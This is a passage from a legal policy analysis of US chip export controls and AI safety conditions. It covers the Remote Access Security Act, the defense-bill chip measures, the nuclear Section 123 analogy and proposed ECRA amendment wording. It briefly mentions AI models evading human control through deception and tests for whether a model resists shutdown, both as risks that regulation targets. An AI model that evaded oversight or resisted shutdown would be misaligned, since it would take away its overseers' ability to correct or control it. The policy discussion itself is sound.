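- BIS has no general power over Americans who help train AI models abroad.
- BIS may attach safety conditions but has no duty to do so.
- A later administration can drop the conditions.

No pending chip bill appears to require foreign buyers to test models, report what the models do, or limit training. Several bills would close other parts of these gaps.

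### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the law blog CM Trade Law (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). ECRA controls exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add "remote access" to that list. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to US security or foreign policy. The version introduced in April 2025 did not require that determination.

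The bill's most useful change for AI safety is a few words in section 4813(a)(5), which gives BIS its power over licenses and conditions. The change would let BIS require a license for remote access itself and include a testing duty in that license. The tenant in Kuala Lumpur that rents the Malaysian operator's chips would then owe the duty directly to BIS, so the operator would not have to impose it by contract. BIS could do the same for foreign customers of American-owned data centers in Malaysia or Virginia. But an American developer could still rent the Malaysian chips without such a license, because the bill covers only access by foreign persons.

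The bill is more lenient than ECRA in one respect. BIS can impose a civil penalty for an illegal export even if the company made an innocent mistake, but under the bill, remote access would be a violation only if the company was at least negligent. The Secretary would also have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules on remote access, though BIS would not need their approval.

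The House bill closes only the gap on computing services. It adds remote access to ECRA's statement of policy but does not add a new purpose. An earlier version came closer to adding one. According to the bill-tracking website Bill Sponsor, it named three dangerous kinds of AI model that someone might train by remote access: those that could make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enable cyberattacks, or "permit the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The House passed that version in the previous Congress, but the Senate did not, and the 2026 text has no such list.

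The Senate's companion bill, *S. 3519* (2025), has been with the Banking Committee since December 2025. The new authority would end after ten years, according to *S3519*, a summary on the website PolicyRisk. The bill covers only users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), its lead sponsor. That would exclude the tenant in Kuala Lumpur unless it had ties to one of those countries, so the House definition would better suit an official who wants to use remote access licenses for AI safety.

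### The chip bills in the defense package

Three other bills are closer to becoming law because congressional leaders plan to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to add the chip measures (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text was not yet out on December 4, so its details may differ from those described here.

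The Chip Security Act most directly addresses BIS's lack of a duty to act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" within a year that every covered chip sent abroad have a security mechanism that helps show whether someone has diverted it. Commerce could choose the mechanism, such as measuring a chip's response time or auditing the site. Because the duty would cover exported chips whether or not they need a license, it could reach the Japanese buyer and the American-owned data center in Malaysia, which license conditions cannot.

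The act concerns only where chips are. An auditor who visits the Malaysian operator to count its H200s could also read its safety test records, but only if another rule required the operator to keep them. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that the act requires only "periodic" audits. If the operator knows the date in advance, it can move equipment before the auditors arrive. A statute that required safety audits should require that they happen on short notice.

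The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal reports that it also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, which would partly close the gap on computing services. Faisal also reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chip sales, which would make it harder for an administration to approve a sale quietly. But Congress could only block a license, so the review would do little for a member who wants the sale to go ahead with a testing duty. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment and close none of the five gaps.

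The sponsors of these bills are mostly trying to keep American chips away from China. At a hearing on December 3, Scott complained about smuggling and about Chinese developers who use chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, has a broader aim. She said she would fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A bill that ties chip exports to safety duties is more likely to come from her effort than from this year's defense package.

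The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the act could not replace a duty to report serious incidents.

### Bills aimed at AI developers

Two wider proposals could affect AI training abroad, though neither is mainly about exports. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. If such a ban applied only to work inside the United States, developers would have a strong reason to move their largest training runs to places like Malaysia. Conditions on chip exports would then matter more.

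In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier AI companies that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. If Congress applied the law to American companies wherever they train models, it would cover an American developer that rents the Malaysian operator's chips, even if the export license did not name that developer. BIS would still need license conditions to reach the operator and its foreign customers.

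### How Congress handles nuclear exports

Much of the danger from nuclear exports, as from AI chips, comes from what the buyer makes with them. A reactor produces plutonium, which a country can use in a bomb. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have an agreement with a country before exporting reactors or nuclear fuel to it. Congress set most of the agreement's required terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The table lists the main terms for countries without nuclear weapons and what each might mean for chips in Malaysia.

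| Section 123 requires | Equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on exported equipment and on nuclear material produced with it, for as long as the partner controls them | Checks on the chips and tests of models trained on them, for as long as the chips are in Malaysia |
| International safeguards on all the partner's peaceful nuclear activities | Tests and reports at every large AI data center in Malaysia, including those with Chinese chips |
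| No use for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose | No use for weapons or military work |
| No retransfer, enrichment or reprocessing without US consent | No resale of chips, and no training above a set size, without US consent |
| A US right to demand equipment and material back if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement | A US right to demand the chips back after a serious breach |

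The first two rows cover the conditions for which ECRA gives BIS the weakest support. In nuclear law, Congress expressly covered both what the exported equipment produces and the partner's other facilities. A challenger could argue that Congress knows how to grant such powers and did not do so in ECRA. This argument is reasonable against conditions on Chinese chips but weaker against a test of models that use the licensed chips, because ECRA's word "conditions" is broad enough that Congress did not have to list each one.

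Section 123 also gives Congress time to object. The President submits the proposed agreement, and Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. Long recesses don't count, so the review can take much longer than 90 calendar days. The agreement then takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop an agreement. If the President exempts an agreement from one of the required terms, it takes effect only if Congress approves it.

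To copy this model, the United States would have to negotiate an agreement with Malaysia before any exporter could ship the 50,000 H200s. The Malaysian government would accept the duties itself, which would answer most of its objection to American officials regulating a Malaysian company. The exporter would still need a license for the chips, as reactor exporters do for reactors.

The nuclear model has two practical problems. First, nuclear safeguards rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and no comparable body inspects AI data centers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that their methods for checking chip exports could later help monitor international AI agreements, but most of those methods show where chips are or who uses them, not how an AI model behaves. Second, a few months of review hardly matter for a reactor that takes years to build and runs for decades, but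 an AI chip can lose much of its commercial value while two governments negotiate. Congress should therefore require agreements only for very large data centers and leave smaller orders to ordinary licensing.

### Does asking Congress concede the point?

Opponents of a safety condition could treat a request for new powers as an admission that BIS doesn't have them. In June 2026, for example, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, urged Congress to pass the bill because BIS "has no authority to require a license" when adversaries train AI models on controlled chips remotely. Five months later, BIS used existing law to require licenses for chips in data centers that supply such remote computing. A company fighting that rule could quote the bill's supporters to argue that BIS lacked the authority to issue it.

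BIS could reply that its rule controls the chips, while the bill would control the service. It could also cite *Changji Esquel*, in which Katsas answered a similar argument by noting that a pending bill can settle a dispute or turn a permission into a duty. A safety bill could do both by settling whether "conditions" include model tests and requiring BIS to impose them.

Katsas added that later legislative history is not a legitimate guide to an earlier statute "even under de novo review", in which a court decides the question afresh. BIS could therefore make this argument even if a court reviewed a condition without the usual deference. The facts would also favor BIS, because both houses had passed versions of the bill at issue in *Changji Esquel*, while only the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act.

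The House once passed a text that named AI models able to evade human control, but the 2026 text leaves them out, as a challenger could point out. The 2026 text also leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, and it lets the Secretary decide which uses pose a serious risk, so the omission looks more like a change of drafting method than a decision that loss of control doesn't matter.

An agency's own statements can weaken its claim to existing authority more than a pending bill can. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco products as customarily marketed. One reason was that the agency had told Congress for decades that it lacked this power, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws against that background. Commerce officials who testify for a safety bill should therefore ask Congress to confirm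 and require the conditions, not say that BIS needs the bill to act. Repeated failures to pass such a bill would also weaken BIS's case if a court applied the major questions doctrine.

### A statute or existing power

*Brown & Williamson* also shows how a new law can narrow an old one. Courts give little weight to a bill that failed, but they have to fit an enacted statute together with earlier ones. If Congress passed a law that let BIS require tests for biological weapons, without mentioning any others, the Malaysian operator could argue that Congress had decided which tests BIS may require and that hacking tests were not among them. BIS can defend both kinds of test under existing law. The new law could therefore leave BIS with less power than it has today, unless Congress added a sentence to preserve the agency's other powers.

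Legislation is also slow. Representative Mike Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and twenty months later it was still not law. BIS put its November 2026 rule on the same problem into effect within days. If a new model could design pathogens, BIS could add a test to the next license without waiting for Congress to vote.

A numerical limit fixed in a statute becomes outdated as technology improves. In the defense authorization act for 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a set speed to riskier countries. The President could raise that speed only 180 days after reporting to Congress. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. A training limit of 10^26 operations would have the same problem.

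The main advantage of a statute is that a later administration can't repeal it alone. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months, and a testing duty in a license could disappear as easily. The public might not know, because license terms are usually confidential. With a statute, companies would also know in advance what they must do. And both American companies and Malaysia's government would see a duty that Congress debated and voted on as more legitimate than one an official wrote into a single license.

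Even a statute can go unenforced. Congress passed a law in 2024 to force the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app, and in 2025 President Trump repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. If BIS ignored a duty to impose safety conditions, few people would have standing to sue, and ECRA would bar an ordinary challenge. But some rules last without a statute because companies like them. In 2016 BIS exempted data from export controls if companies encrypted it to a set standard. According to rebuilding.tech, all the major US cloud providers now offer services that meet the standard, and the government later copied the exemption into its rules for military technology.

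BIS can require weapons tests and incident reports in individual licenses without waiting for Congress, and experience with those licenses would help Congress write a better law. The case for legislation is much stronger for tests of whether a model resists shutdown and for worldwide limits on training, because existing law supports them poorly and they would raise the largest political questions.

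### Model wording

A short amendment to ECRA could cover most of this:

> 1. In section 4811(2), add: "(H) To prevent AI models trained or run on controlled items from helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction or disrupt critical infrastructure, and from evading human control in ways that could cause serious harm across borders. Controls for this purpose significantly further the foreign policy of the United States."
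>
> 2. In section 4813(a)(5), add: "(C) requiring any person who receives or uses advanced computing items abroad to test models trained or run on those items for the dangers in section 4811(2)(H), to report incidents involving those dangers, and to limit the computing power used to train such models. The Secretary shall require an authorization with suitable conditions of each kind before any recipient obtains, in any twelve months, items abroad with a combined total processing performance above 500 million. This subparagraph does not limit the conditions available under subparagraph (A)."
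>
> 3. At the end of section 4813, add: "Thirty days after notifying Congress, the Secretary may update the tests or raise the threshold in subsection (a)(5)(C) by up to 50 percent a year. A waiver of a condition required by that subparagraph takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it."

The second sentence of the new purpose is needed because section 4811(1) separately limits export controls to military and foreign-policy grounds. Without it, a challenger could accept that Congress had added AI safety to the list of purposes and still argue that a particular control did not meet the limits in paragraph (1). Even with it, BIS would have to show that each condition was necessary.

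The 500 million TPP threshold equals about 31,600 H200s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in about three months at 40 percent utilization. The Malaysian order of 790 million TPP would exceed it. The same order from a Japanese company or from an American cloud provider in Malaysia would also exceed it, though neither needs a license today. The words "receives or uses" would also cover cloud customers, including American developers. The amendment would not cover models that never use controlled chips. Congress could extend it to them, as it extended nuclear export conditions to a partner's other facilities, but should do so only through agreements with the countries concerned.

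The review clause follows the stricter rule in section 123, under which an exemption needs Congress's approval. It uses a joint resolution, which goes to the President for signature, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive by a vote of one house. The yearly limit on raising the threshold prevents a Secretary from ending the duty by setting the threshold too high for anyone to reach. A Secretary could still approve a very easy test, so Congress should also require a yearly public report on which tests BIS accepted and how many models failed them.

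The amendment would leave one of the five gaps partly open. It would not apply to an American engineer who helps a foreign company train a dangerous model entirely on Chinese chips, because that engineer uses no controlled item. Congress could add such work to the activities listed in section 4812(a), as it added support for foreign security services in 2022. It would have to define the work narrowly, perhaps as knowing help with a model that has failed a weapons test. Otherwise, an engineer could need a license to fix an ordinary chatbot.
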